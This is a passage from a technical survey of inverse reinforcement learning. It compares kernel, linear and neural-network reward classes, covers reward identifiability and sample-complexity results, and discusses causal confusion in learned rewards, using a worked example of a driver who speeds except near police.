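The vector $k_u(x)$ contains the similarities between $x$ and the inducing points. Levine and colleagues use every state in the demonstrations as an inducing point, then add random states until the set reaches a chosen size. The time needed to compute the remaining rewards grows only linearly with the number of states.

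The Gaussian kernel is non-degenerate, but GPIRL computes the reward as a weighted sum of $n$ similarities. With the kernel parameters fixed, its reward class has at most $n$ dimensions, like that of any linear method with $n$ features. In GPIRL, the similarities serve as the features, so nobody has to write them by hand. Most of them centre on situations the expert visited, and changing one relevance weight reshapes them all.

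The choice of points therefore limits the reward class too. Suppose the only inducing points are the two situations the driver chooses, fast on a clear road and slow near police. Driving fast near police and driving slowly on a clear road each have a similarity of 0.5 to both points, so every reward in the class gives them the same value, although their true values are -1 and 0. Some rewards in the class still explain the driver's choices of speed, but none is the driver's true reward. The extra random points help with this limitation.

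### GPIRL against linear rewards, FIRL and boosting

The first test uses objectworld, a grid where rewards depend on the distance to objects of two colours. Choi and Kim later used the same kind of grid. Each demonstration is a path of 8 steps. Levine and colleagues computed the best policy for each learned reward and measured how much value that policy lost under the true reward, both on the training grid and on four new ones.

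With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards consistently performed as well as the true reward. The results stayed similar when the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, which increased the number of yes/no features from 128 to 768. FIRL and maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward improved with more demonstrations but still performed worse than GPIRL, even when the linear method had a prior that favoured few features. FIRL treated the expert's mistakes as deliberate, so it learned an overly complex reward that made them optimal.

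The second test used a three-lane highway. The expert drove as fast as possible, but within two car-lengths of police it stayed below twice the speed of traffic. With yes/no features, GPIRL was only slightly better than the other methods on the highway used for training. It was much better on new highways, which suggests that the other methods had explained the behaviour with the wrong features. The results were similar with 2 to 16 demonstrations from people driving the simulated car.

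Levine and colleagues also ran MMPBoost and LEARCH, making theirs one of the few direct comparisons of boosting with a kernel reward. Both boosting methods consistently did worse than GPIRL, FIRL and linear maximum entropy IRL. However, the conditions didn't favour them, because the synthetic demonstrations were random samples from the maximum entropy model that GPIRL assumes, while the boosting methods treat demonstrations as close to optimal. Levine and colleagues also chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect linear maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when good features are already known.

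The human demonstrations are more realistic, but the drivers were trying to follow a rule that the researchers knew. These demonstrations therefore test whether GPIRL can recover a known preference from imperfect driving, which is easier to check than what drivers want on a real road. Choi and Kim's highway test and Rucker and colleagues' tests on random grids give GPIRL some independent support, because competitors ran both.

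Qiao and Beling (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, also put a Gaussian process on the reward, but they represent each observed decision as a preference for the chosen action over the alternatives. They find the most probable reward by convex optimisation, which avoids the search among local optima. They tested the method on small numerical problems.

### When hand-picked features need fewer demonstrations

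GPIRL solves the whole decision problem in every round, which is impractical for a robot arm with continuous joint angles and velocities. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid this by looking only at the neighbourhood of each demonstration. For an action sequence $\mathbf u$ with total reward $r(\mathbf u)$, the maximum entropy model divides $e^{r(\mathbf u)}$ by its integral over every possible sequence. If a quadratic function replaces $r$ around the demonstration, the integral has a closed form, and

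$$\log P(\mathbf u) \approx \tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1}g + \tfrac12\log|-H| - \tfrac d2\log 2\pi.$$

Here $g$ and $H$ contain the first and second derivatives of the total reward with respect to the $d$ action values. The first term is zero when the demonstration is at a peak of the reward and negative otherwise. The second term is larger for steeper peaks.

For a single action with reward $-c(u-u^*)^2$, if the expert misses the peak $u^*$ by $\delta$, the log-likelihood of the action is $-c\delta^2+\tfrac12\log 2c$ plus a constant. It is highest at $c = 1/(2\delta^2)$. A miss of 0.5 gives $c=2$ and a miss of 0.1 gives $c=50$, so more precise behaviour leads to a stronger learned preference.

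The demonstration only has to be better than nearby alternatives, so the method can learn from a driver who takes every turn well on a poor route. However, it does not use the extra information in a demonstration that is optimal overall. It also requires features that change smoothly with the state and actions.

Levine and Koltun compared a linear reward with a Gaussian-process reward in this framework. The true reward had a peak surrounded by four pits. In a navigation task, the features were 25 bumps on a grid, and a weighted sum of them could express the true reward. Both versions learned the correct policy, but the linear version needed fewer demonstrations. In a task with a two-link robot arm, they also tried replacing the bumps with just the coordinates of the arm's tip, and only the Gaussian-process version could learn from these. A kernel therefore helps when the designer doesn't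 know good features, but requires more demonstrations than a linear reward when the designer does.

They then applied the Gaussian-process version to people driving a simulated car in three styles. The table compares the learned driving with human demonstrations that were not used in training. "Close" means within two car-lengths of another car.

| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind (s) | Time close in front (s) |
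|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgating | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgating | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The styles are clearly recognisable, although the learned tailgater drives about 18 km/h slower than the human driver. Nobody knows the true reward, so similar behaviour is the only check. The test has no linear version for comparison, so it doesn't show what the kernel contributed. The features were also well chosen for the task: speed, distance from the lane centre, and bumps that cover the front, back and sides of other cars.

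### Density matching: a reward from visits alone

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Density Matching Reward Learning*, need neither a planner nor the transition probabilities. They estimate how often the expert visits each state-action pair, using a kernel to smooth the recorded visits into a density $\hat\mu$. The reward is the function that is highest where this density is highest, with a penalty on its norm:

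$$\max_R\ \sum_{x\in U}\hat\mu(x)R(x) - \frac\lambda2\|R\|^2$$

$U$ is a set of inducing points. The reward is again a weighted sum of similarities to these points, and with a second penalty, $\frac\beta2\|\alpha\|^2$, the weights are

$$\alpha = (\lambda K+\beta I)^{-1}K\hat\mu.$$

The method solves one matrix equation instead of repeatedly planning and updating. Because short trajectories depend heavily on where they start, it gives later steps more weight in the density.

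The drawback of this simplicity is that, without the second penalty, the reward is proportional to $K\hat\mu$, a smoothed map of where the expert goes. The method can therefore give a situation high reward only because it is common, as can the feature selection of Baimukashev and colleagues.

The driver shows how that can go wrong. If police are near half the time, the visitation counts are 5 for driving fast on a clear road and 5 for driving slowly near police. With a similarity of 0.5 at distance 1, both situations get a reward of 6.25 and the other two get 5, so the best policy copies the expert. If police are near only a quarter of the time, the counts become 7.5 and 2.5:

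| Situation | Expert's count | Density-matching reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, police not near | 7.5 | 8.125 |
| Slow, police not near | 0 | 5 |
| Fast, police near | 0 | 5 |
| Slow, police near | 2.5 | 4.375 |

The learned driver speeds past police because this resembles speeding on a clear road, which the expert does often. The mistake disappears only if the similarity at distance 1 is below one third. KPIRL avoids the mistake by subtracting the learner's visits from the expert's before smoothing.

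Choi and colleagues prove a bound comparing the learned reward with the one their method would return given the exact density. The bound shrinks as the density estimate improves, but it doesn't limit how much a policy trained on the learned reward loses under the expert's true reward.

In simulated grid worlds, the kernel version lost less value than the competing methods when the true reward was nonlinear in the features. When the reward was linear, it did about as well as GPIRL on a 16-by-16 grid, but maximum entropy IRL and maximum margin planning beat it on a 32-by-32 grid. The experts in these tests were computed optimal policies. The researchers also drove a simulated car by hand in three styles. They report that their method copied the styles better and drove more safely and stably than maximum entropy IRL, GPIRL and relative entropy IRL.

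*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues) uses kernels differently, to estimate how likely the demonstrations are under a candidate reward, based on examples of behaviour under known rewards. The kernels don't determine which reward functions the method can represent. In problems with many state variables, the method uses a weighted sum of chosen features as the reward, so it has all the limits of a linear reward.

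### Kernel rewards for large populations

In recent theoretical work, *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) combines kernels with maximum causal entropy to study populations so large that any one agent has a negligible effect. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to the population's distribution $\mu$ over states, for example to how congested the roads are. The game is in equilibrium when the agents' policy is optimal given $\mu$ and keeps the population at $\mu$.

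The learner observes an equilibrium with policy $\pi_E$ and distribution $\mu_E$. It looks for the most random policy that satisfies two constraints: the population must stay at $\mu_E$, and the policy's kernel feature expectations must equal the expert's. A Lagrangian turns constraints into prices by adding each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an adjustable amount. Here the multipliers are a number $\lambda(x)$ for each state and a whole function $h$ from the RKHS. Apart from terms that don't depend on the policy, the problem becomes

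$$\max_\pi\ H(\pi) + \sum_{x,a}\rho_\pi(x,a)\,\big[\lambda(x)+h(x,a,\mu_E)\big],$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy. This is an ordinary decision problem with a bonus for randomness, and the bracket is its reward. The multipliers are therefore the learned reward, and the solution is the same $e^{Q-V}$ policy that GPIRL uses.

The learner finds the multipliers by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. For $h$, the gradient is

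$$\sum_{x,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(x,a)-\rho_\pi(x,a)\big)\,k\big((x,a,\mu_E),\cdot\big).$$

The gradient is the smoothed gap in visits that KPIRL uses as its reward, and each step adds a multiple of the gradient to the learned reward. When the gradient reaches zero, both constraints hold.

The driver example is a useful check that needs no population. Suppose police are near half the time and the learner starts with a reward of zero, so it chooses each speed half the time. The expert's visitation counts minus the learner's are then 2.5 for each of the expert's two choices and -2.5 for each alternative. With the linear features, these differences cancel, so the learner keeps choosing at random. With the Gaussian kernel, one step of size 1 gives the expert's choices a reward of 0.625 and the alternatives -0.625. The learner then makes the expert's choice 78% of the time.

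Anahtarci and colleagues prove that the gradient goes to zero if the step size is small enough. They assume that the learner knows $\mu_E$ and the expert's feature expectations exactly, and they leave the effect of limited data for future work. They also cover games in which the population changes over a fixed number of steps. They argue that maximising the likelihood with a separate reward for each step would not be enough in these games, because they can show only that the feature expectations match when summed over all steps. They instead minimise the Lagrangian's maximum over policies, which makes the feature expectations match at every step.

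### The routing experiment

Their experiment has four levels of traffic and two routes. Drivers prefer the shorter main road in light traffic and the alternative in heavy traffic. The linear reward adds up separate contributions from the traffic level, the route and the population, with 10 parameters. The kernel reward has 12, including weights for 8 reference points. The table shows how often each driver takes the main road:

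| Traffic | Expert | Linear reward | Kernel reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Light to medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Medium to heavy | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Heavy | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The policy error was 11.60% for the linear reward and 0.10% for the kernel reward. The linear reward does worse for the same reason as with the driver and the police. It adds up separate contributions, so it can't make the immediate benefit of a route depend on the traffic. Under the linear reward, the driver still slightly prefers the alternative route in heavy traffic, because the two routes lead to different traffic later.

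This result clearly illustrates the representational limit, but it is weak evidence for kernels in particular. Anahtarci and colleagues deliberately left out features that combine traffic and route, and they note that including these features would allow a perfect fit. This would take only 8 indicators, one for each combination of traffic and route, whereas the linear reward has 10 parameters. Four of those 10 are wasted because they multiply population shares that never change during learning. The kernel's 8 reference points are the same 8 combinations, so it can give each one its own reward and never has to generalise to a new one.

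The demonstrations are also artificial, because the researchers wrote down the expert's policy and computed its statistics from formulas instead of using recorded trips. The published numbers don't quite form an equilibrium, because one step under the stated policy and transition probabilities raises the share of drivers in heavy traffic from 5% to about 7.9%. The step size, 0.003, is more than ten times what the convergence theorem allows for these settings, though the run did converge.

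Alkır and colleagues extend the method to agents who care about long-run average reward instead of discounted reward. Discounting normally ensures that the equations for $Q$ and $V$ have a unique solution that repeated updates can find. In place of discounting, they assume that every action, taken in any state, has at least a small fixed chance of leading to certain states. Subtracting that common part leaves transition probabilities that add up to less than 1, and this shortfall has the same effect as discounting. In their example, the chance of moving to each of four states is always at least 0.05, so the remaining probabilities add up to 0.8.

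The example is a choice between two service providers, with four states and two actions. The true reward includes a logarithm of each provider's market share, a cost for switching and a penalty for using the less preferred provider. After 80,000 gradient steps, the largest error in any action probability was 0.065, and the recovered population shares were within 0.004 of the true ones. Some error is unavoidable, because the expert always makes the same choice in each state and the $e^{Q-V}$ policy gives every action a positive probability. As in the routing test, the learner had exact statistics and one reference point for every combination of state and action. The test did not include a linear reward for comparison.

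### Making kernels cheaper

With four states, the size of the Gram matrix doesn't matter. *Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization* (Long, Ok and colleagues, 2024) handles larger datasets. Inverse optimisation infers the objective behind observed decisions, and here the objective lies in an RKHS. A version of the representer theorem reduces the search to a finite convex problem that grows with the data. To avoid solving the whole problem at once, the paper's algorithm, Sequential Selection Optimization, repeatedly picks a few variables and improves them while holding the others fixed.

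They tested it on learning from demonstrations in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use for robot control. This problem is much larger than a four-state game, but the demonstrations still come from trained programs. Like RCAL's scores, the learned objective ranks the actions in the current state without planning ahead, so it is just as hard to transfer to a new environment.

### Neural-network rewards

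The main rival to a kernel reward is a neural network, which learns its own features in its inner layers. Maximum entropy IRL needs only a small change to train one. If the reward $R_w$ has parameters $w$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_w}(s,a)\big)\,\frac{\partial R_w(s,a)}{\partial w}.$$

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) introduced a method for learning a reward represented by a neural network. The learner plans under the current reward, compares its state visits with the expert's, and passes the difference back through the network. This step uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each parameter affects a network's output. For a linear reward, the derivative with respect to the parameters is simply the feature vector.

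"Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares its neural network with GPIRL on objectworld, where the two performed similarly given enough demonstrations. It also introduces a harder test, binaryworld, in which every cell is either blue or red. A cell's reward depends on the 3-by-3 block around it: 1 if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, -1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. The network did better than GPIRL on this task.

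The reason is GPIRL's similarity measure. A block with four blue cells and one with five can differ in a single cell, so a Gaussian kernel rates them as very similar, yet their rewards are opposites. Two different blocks with four blue cells each have the same reward but differ in at least two cells. Relevance weights can't correct this, because all nine cells matter equally. GPIRL can still represent the reward, but it may need examples of many of the 512 possible blocks, while a network can learn to count the blue cells. The task would also be easy for GPIRL if a designer supplied that count as a feature.

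Neural networks are also faster to evaluate after training. A network takes the same time to compute a reward however many demonstrations it learned from, while a kernel method has to compare each new situation with all its reference points.

The 2015 method still needs a planner and known transition probabilities. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) removed both requirements in *Guided Cost Learning*. They estimate the sum over all trajectories from a sample, weighting each trajectory by how likely the sampling policy was to produce it. They train the policy on the cost function as it improves, so the samples move towards the trajectories that contribute most to the sum. They used the method to teach a real robot to place a plate in a rack and to pour from a cup, from demonstrations people gave by guiding its arm. These tests are closer to practical use than a game with exact expert statistics.

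However, neural networks did worse than short polynomials in the 2025 study by Baimukashev and colleagues, and worse than expert-taught features in the tests of FERL.

IRL papers from 2025 and 2026 represent the reward in different ways. *Masked IRL* uses a neural network, GRACE uses programs, Baimukashev and colleagues use polynomials, and Alkır and colleagues consider both linear and kernel rewards.

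## What a richer reward class costs

A larger reward class is more likely to contain the expert's reward, but it also contains more rewards that explain the same behaviour. The learner can then fit the demonstrations better, but it is harder to tell which reward produced them. The learner may also need more data, and it has more ways to reward something that only occurs alongside what the expert wants.

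### Many rewards for one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what can be inferred about a reward from a policy. Their agent maximizes reward plus $\lambda$ times the randomness (entropy) of its choices, so its policy is $\pi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=1$, this is the model used by GPIRL and the mean-field methods. Cao et al. assume that the learner knows the policy, $\lambda$, the discount factor and the transition probabilities perfectly.

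Even then, one can pick any function $v$ of the state and find a reward that explains the policy:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

To see why, suppose $v$ is the value of each state under this reward. Adding the discounted future value to $R(s,a)$ cancels the last term and leaves $Q(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$. Substituting this into the policy formula recovers $\pi$. The value function is also consistent, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and so $\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda} = v(s)$. The terms with $v$ are a form of reward shaping.

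With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 reward values. The policy has only four independent probabilities per state, 40 in all, so 10 directions remain free, one for each value of $v$. One of them adds the same constant to every reward, which is harmless. The other nine can change what a reader might infer about the agent from the reward.

Cao and colleagues tried a problem of this size with randomly generated rewards and a discount factor of 0.95. They fitted a reward to the exact policy six times, each time from a different random starting point. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. More demonstrations could not have helped, because the learner already had the exact policy.

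### Features, kernels and the choice between equivalent rewards

The driver who likes speed except near police shows what this freedom looks like. Let $\lambda=1$, so that the driver speeds 73% of the time on a clear road and 27% of the time near police. Speed has no effect on where police turn up, so the shaping terms depend only on whether police are near. They add some amount $a$ to both rewards on a clear road and some amount $b$ to both rewards near police:

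| Situation | Every reward that fits | Driver's own | Smallest Gaussian-kernel norm | Fewest features, using *slow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, police not near | $1+a$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast, police near | $-1+b$ | -1 | -0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, police not near | $a$ | 0 | -0.5 | -1 |
| Slow, police near | $b$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the only features are *fast* and *fast × police*, every reward in the class is zero for driving slowly. This excludes both shaping directions by forcing $a$ and $b$ to be zero, so the policy identifies the driver's reward exactly.

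In the larger problem, 40 features chosen at random would normally exclude all 10 directions, but real features aren't random. A constant feature always adds a free direction, as does any feature that depends only on things the expert can't influence. Excluding directions helps only if the class still contains the true reward. No reward built from *fast*, *police* and a constant fits this driver.

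A kernel with an invertible Gram matrix over all state-action pairs admits all the shaping directions, so the penalty on the norm determines which of the fitting rewards is learned. For the Gaussian kernel with a similarity of 0.5 at distance 1, the driver's own reward has a squared norm of 16/3, while the reward in the fourth column has a squared norm of 4, the smallest of any reward that fits. Even with unlimited data and a penalty that weakens as the data grow, the solution approaches this wrong reward, which is the one the kernel projection algorithm found earlier.

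Sparse selection makes a different choice. With a constant, *fast*, *police* and their product as candidates, it recovers the driver's own reward, which needs two features while every other reward that fits needs more. That result depends on how the designer recorded speed. Replacing *fast* with *slow* keeps the same information in the candidates, but the shortest list then gives the reward in the last column, which describes a driver who hates going slowly on a clear road and enjoys it near police.

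Regularisation and sparse selection are still useful, since a learner has to return some reward and a simple one is often a sensible guess. But when several rewards are equivalent, the designer's choices determine which one these methods select.

### When the ambiguity matters

If the aim is to copy the driver on the same roads, any of the rewards in the table will do, because they all lead to the same policy. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) likewise distinguish imitation in the same environment, where what matters is the distribution of trajectories that the learned reward produces, from transfer to a new environment, where recovering the reward itself matters.

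Now suppose the driver must choose between two streets where heavy traffic forces everyone to drive slowly, and only one has police. The driver doesn't care which street to take. A planner with the smallest-norm reward gets 0.5 per step on the street with police and -0.5 on the other, so it chooses the street with police. The reward in the last column makes this preference twice as strong.

The shaping terms were harmless on the old roads because they contained the old transition probabilities. Once the driver's choices affect where police are nearby, those probabilities are wrong and the terms no longer cancel. A reward that also depends on the next state can avoid this, because adding $v(s)-\gamma v(s')$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any transition probabilities. A reward on state-action pairs has to replace $v(s')$ with its average in the training environment.

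Ambiguity also matters when people read a reward as a description of someone's values. Someone inspecting the fourth column would conclude that the driver likes driving slowly past police as much as speeding on a clear road. The driver's behaviour neither supports nor rules out this conclusion.

### Watching the expert somewhere else

More varied evidence can settle the question. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same reward at work in two settings identifies it up to a constant, provided the settings differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. The requirement is roughly that no shaping term can be hidden in both. Formally, if two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy

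$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. With 10 states and 5 actions, this gives 50 equations in 20 unknowns, so it holds easily unless the actions have too little effect on what happens next. In their numerical example, they added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25 to the one for 0.95. The fitted rewards then matched the true reward up to a constant, apart from errors about a tenth as large as before.

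The driver's reward could be identified up to a constant in a city where speeding changes the chance that police are near at the next moment. The driver would then have to weigh the pleasure of speeding against its effect on later encounters, and any such effect is enough. A city that only had more police wouldn't help, and neither would a second discount factor. Speed doesn't affect the future on the current roads, so a patient driver and an impatient one behave alike.

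A weak effect is enough in theory, but in practice it magnifies estimation errors. If speeding raises the chance of police by 0.01 and $\gamma=0.9$, the calculation multiplies an error in the difference between the driver's log-odds of speeding in the two cities by about 111. If speeding raises the chance by 0.5, the factor is about 2.2. Cao and colleagues warn that small estimation errors can matter a great deal when the equations nearly have more than one solution.

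They also give conditions under which a single environment is enough, including one for rewards that depend only on the state. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, possibly through different actions. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the policy identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects all the states. The result extends to random outcomes if the actions are varied enough. This again identifies the reward by restricting the class, and the restricted class excludes the driver's reward, which depends on the chosen speed.

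A fixed deadline can also help. An expert with little time left has less future to consider, so watching how its choices change as time runs out gives information similar to watching its choices under several discount factors. In this setting, Cao and colleagues assume that the reward stays the same over time, the learner knows any final reward, and the expert can reach all the states by paths of the same length. The available actions must also produce sufficiently varied patterns of visits.

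All these results depend on randomness in the expert's choices. If the expert always takes the best action, we learn only that this action is at least as good as the others, so we can't tell how much better it is.

### A kernel over rewards

Another response to the ambiguity is to keep several rewards instead of choosing one. In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) search for the whole range of rewards that explain the demonstrations. Each reward $R_\theta$ has a few parameters $\theta$. Testing a reward takes a lot of computation because it requires solving the decision problem again, so they use a Gaussian process to predict which untested parameters will explain the demonstrations well.

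GPIRL uses a Gaussian process for the reward itself, and its kernel compares situations. Here the Gaussian process predicts the misfit of a reward, so its kernel has to compare rewards. An ordinary Gaussian kernel on $\theta$ does this badly, because two rewards with very different parameters can lead to the same behaviour. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore describe a reward by how strongly it favours an expert trajectory $\tau$ over a set $F$ of random trajectories with the same starting state and length:

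$$z_\tau(\theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau'\in F}e^{R_\theta(\tau')}}$$

With several expert trajectories, each reward becomes a list of these numbers, and a Gaussian kernel compares the lists.

Adding a constant to the reward raises the total of every trajectory by the same amount, so it cancels in the fraction. For a shaping term $\gamma v(s')-v(s)$, all terms cancel within each trajectory except those for the first and last states. The trajectories share their first state, and discounting makes the last term negligible if they are long. Two rewards that differ only in these ways therefore end up at the same point, so the search doesn't test both.

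On a 6-by-6 grid where an agent collects coins, predictions after 30 tests were much closer to the true misfit with this kernel than with standard ones. The paper also reports that, in artificial and real-world environments, the method found multiple rewards consistent with the demonstrations while solving few decision problems.

The driver example shows a limit of the method. The equivalent rewards in the table differ by an amount that depends on how often police turn up, which varies by chance between trajectories. Because this difference doesn't cancel, the kernel treats the rewards as different even though they lead to the same policy. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that their mapping merges all equivalent rewards, but their argument relies on the 2008 maximum entropy model of trajectories, which is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

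The method can show a designer that several rewards fit, which is less misleading than returning one of them without comment, but somebody still has to decide which one to use in a new environment.

### How much data a reward needs

Identification results assume that the expert's policy is known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the clearest guarantees for a limited number of demonstrations, but only for linear rewards with a finite list of features. They study maximum causal entropy IRL on fixed-length tasks where the learner knows the environment. With $n$ expert trajectories, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The avoidable part of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions shrinks at the same rate. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving them took four times as many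 trajectories instead of twice as many.

When actions have deterministic outcomes and the true reward is in the class, the leading term of the error is proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of trajectories. For the same error, 40 features therefore require about ten times as many trajectories as 4. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $d/n$ in this setting, so no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

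If the reward class doesn't contain the true reward, more data only brings the learner closer to the best reward the class does contain. Levine and Koltun found the same trade-off when they compared linear and kernel rewards.

The guarantee requires every change in the weights to change behaviour by at least some minimum amount, which is harder to satisfy with a richer reward class. A constant feature already breaks this condition, as does *police* for our driver, although the analysis can be adapted to ignore such directions in weight space. The weight error also counts a direction less if it has little effect on behaviour, so the measured error can be small even when a weight that barely affects behaviour is far from correct.

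A non-degenerate kernel can't meet the condition even if the learner ignores the free directions. Its features have a limited total effect on behaviour, and this is spread over infinitely many directions, so some directions must have an arbitrarily small effect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave more general reward classes for future work.

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, allow infinitely many basis functions, such as sines and cosines of increasing frequency, but they study a different problem. Their learner already knows the expert's policy exactly and uses no demonstrations. It estimates the unknown transition probabilities from transitions sampled by trying actions in randomly chosen states.

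Their method describes the transitions with a $k$-by-$k$ table of coefficients and solves a linear program for the reward. The reward must make the expert's action better than every alternative by a margin at each state in a grid. Among the rewards that do, the program selects the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set many of them to zero. If the transitions are smooth enough for $k$ basis functions to describe them well, on the order of $k^2\log(k/\delta)$ samples are enough to succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$.

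Success here means finding a reward that makes the known policy optimal, which need not be the expert's own reward. The constants in the paper's formula can also be large. To estimate a 5-by-5 table to within an error of 0.2 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 138,000 transitions for each action. A 25-by-25 table requires about 5.1 million. Problems need still more transitions when the best available reward only narrowly separates the expert's action from the others.

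Dexter and colleagues tested the method on random problems with polynomial transitions. The failure rate fell as the number of samples grew, roughly as the theory predicts. Their listed settings do not meet the conditions of the main theorem, which suggests that the relationship holds beyond the cases the proof covers.

The basic result applies to a state described by a single number. With more state variables, the required data and computation can grow exponentially. Dexter and colleagues avoid this when the variables fall into small groups that evolve independently, by solving each group separately and adding up the rewards. But such a sum can't represent interactions between groups, like the one between speed and police.

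### Rewards that attach to the wrong thing

A flexible reward can also go wrong by using a pattern that happens to hold in the training data but has nothing to do with the goal, a mistake researchers call causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example of the same kind of mistake in an agent's goal. In a video game where the coin is always on the right, an agent can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin.

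Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how serious this can be. They trained neural-network rewards on preferences between pairs of trajectories, not on expert demonstrations. The tasks were to move a simulated robot arm to a target, to feed a person with a spoon and to scratch a person's itch. A program generated the preferences from a known reward, and each network learned from 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three runs:

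| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for the bad policies trained on them than for successful policies, so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the arm learned to fold up and spin far faster than anything in the comparisons.

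In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned a reward for reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of the distance between them. Moving the spoon behind the person's head makes the signed difference smaller still, so it gets a higher reward than feeding the person.

Common forms of regularisation did not prevent these failures. Tien and colleagues penalised large weights and ended training when the error on validation comparisons stopped falling. Early stopping, which also limits complexity in LEARCH, doesn't help against a false pattern that also holds in the validation data. Penalising policies for straying from the training data made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

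Removing irrelevant features worked much better in the reaching task, where performance fell almost steadily as more of them were left in. This agrees with the highway test, in which distractors hurt MMPBoost more than FIRL. Removing irrelevant features didn't help with feeding because the network misused a relevant feature.

Missing features also hurt the learned reward in a separate version of the feeding task. It led to success 97.3% of the time when the network could observe everything relevant, but only 4.0% when it couldn't observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited observations, so the robot could do the task without observing the food, but the network needed that information to learn the reward.

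In the scratching task, more comparisons, larger networks, perfect preferences and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a good policy. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully, even though the network already had the measurements needed to compute it. A hand-written feature can therefore help more than a flexible reward class.

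These numbers don't carry over directly to IRL, because the networks learned from a fixed set of comparisons and were never trained on the policies that their rewards would produce. Most of the IRL methods described here compare the expert with the learner's current behaviour in each round, so if the learner started spinning its arm, they would soon lower the reward for spinning. This only protects against behaviour the learner tries during training. In a new environment, a false pattern in the learned reward can lead to behaviour that nobody has checked.

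Demonstrations from varied sources offer some protection in that case. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, point out that researchers usually pool demonstrations from several experts and label them all as good behaviour. The learned reward can then reflect the habits of whichever experts appear most often. Suppose most drivers in the data happen to prefer the right lane and a few prefer the left, but all slow down for police. The learned reward may favour the right lane for its own sake.

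Their method keeps each expert's data separate and adds a penalty that favours features with the same relationship to good behaviour for every expert. The police feature has such a relationship, but the lane feature does not. They prefer this to optimising for the worst case among the experts, because a worst-case method can concentrate on whichever expert is hardest to fit, even if that expert's behaviour is unusual. In their tests, policies trained on the new rewards did better when the environment's dynamics changed.

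The method assumes that the experts share a goal and differ only in ways irrelevant to that goal. It also can't remove a false pattern that all the experts share. For example, if they all meet police only at night, the false link between headlights and slow driving remains.
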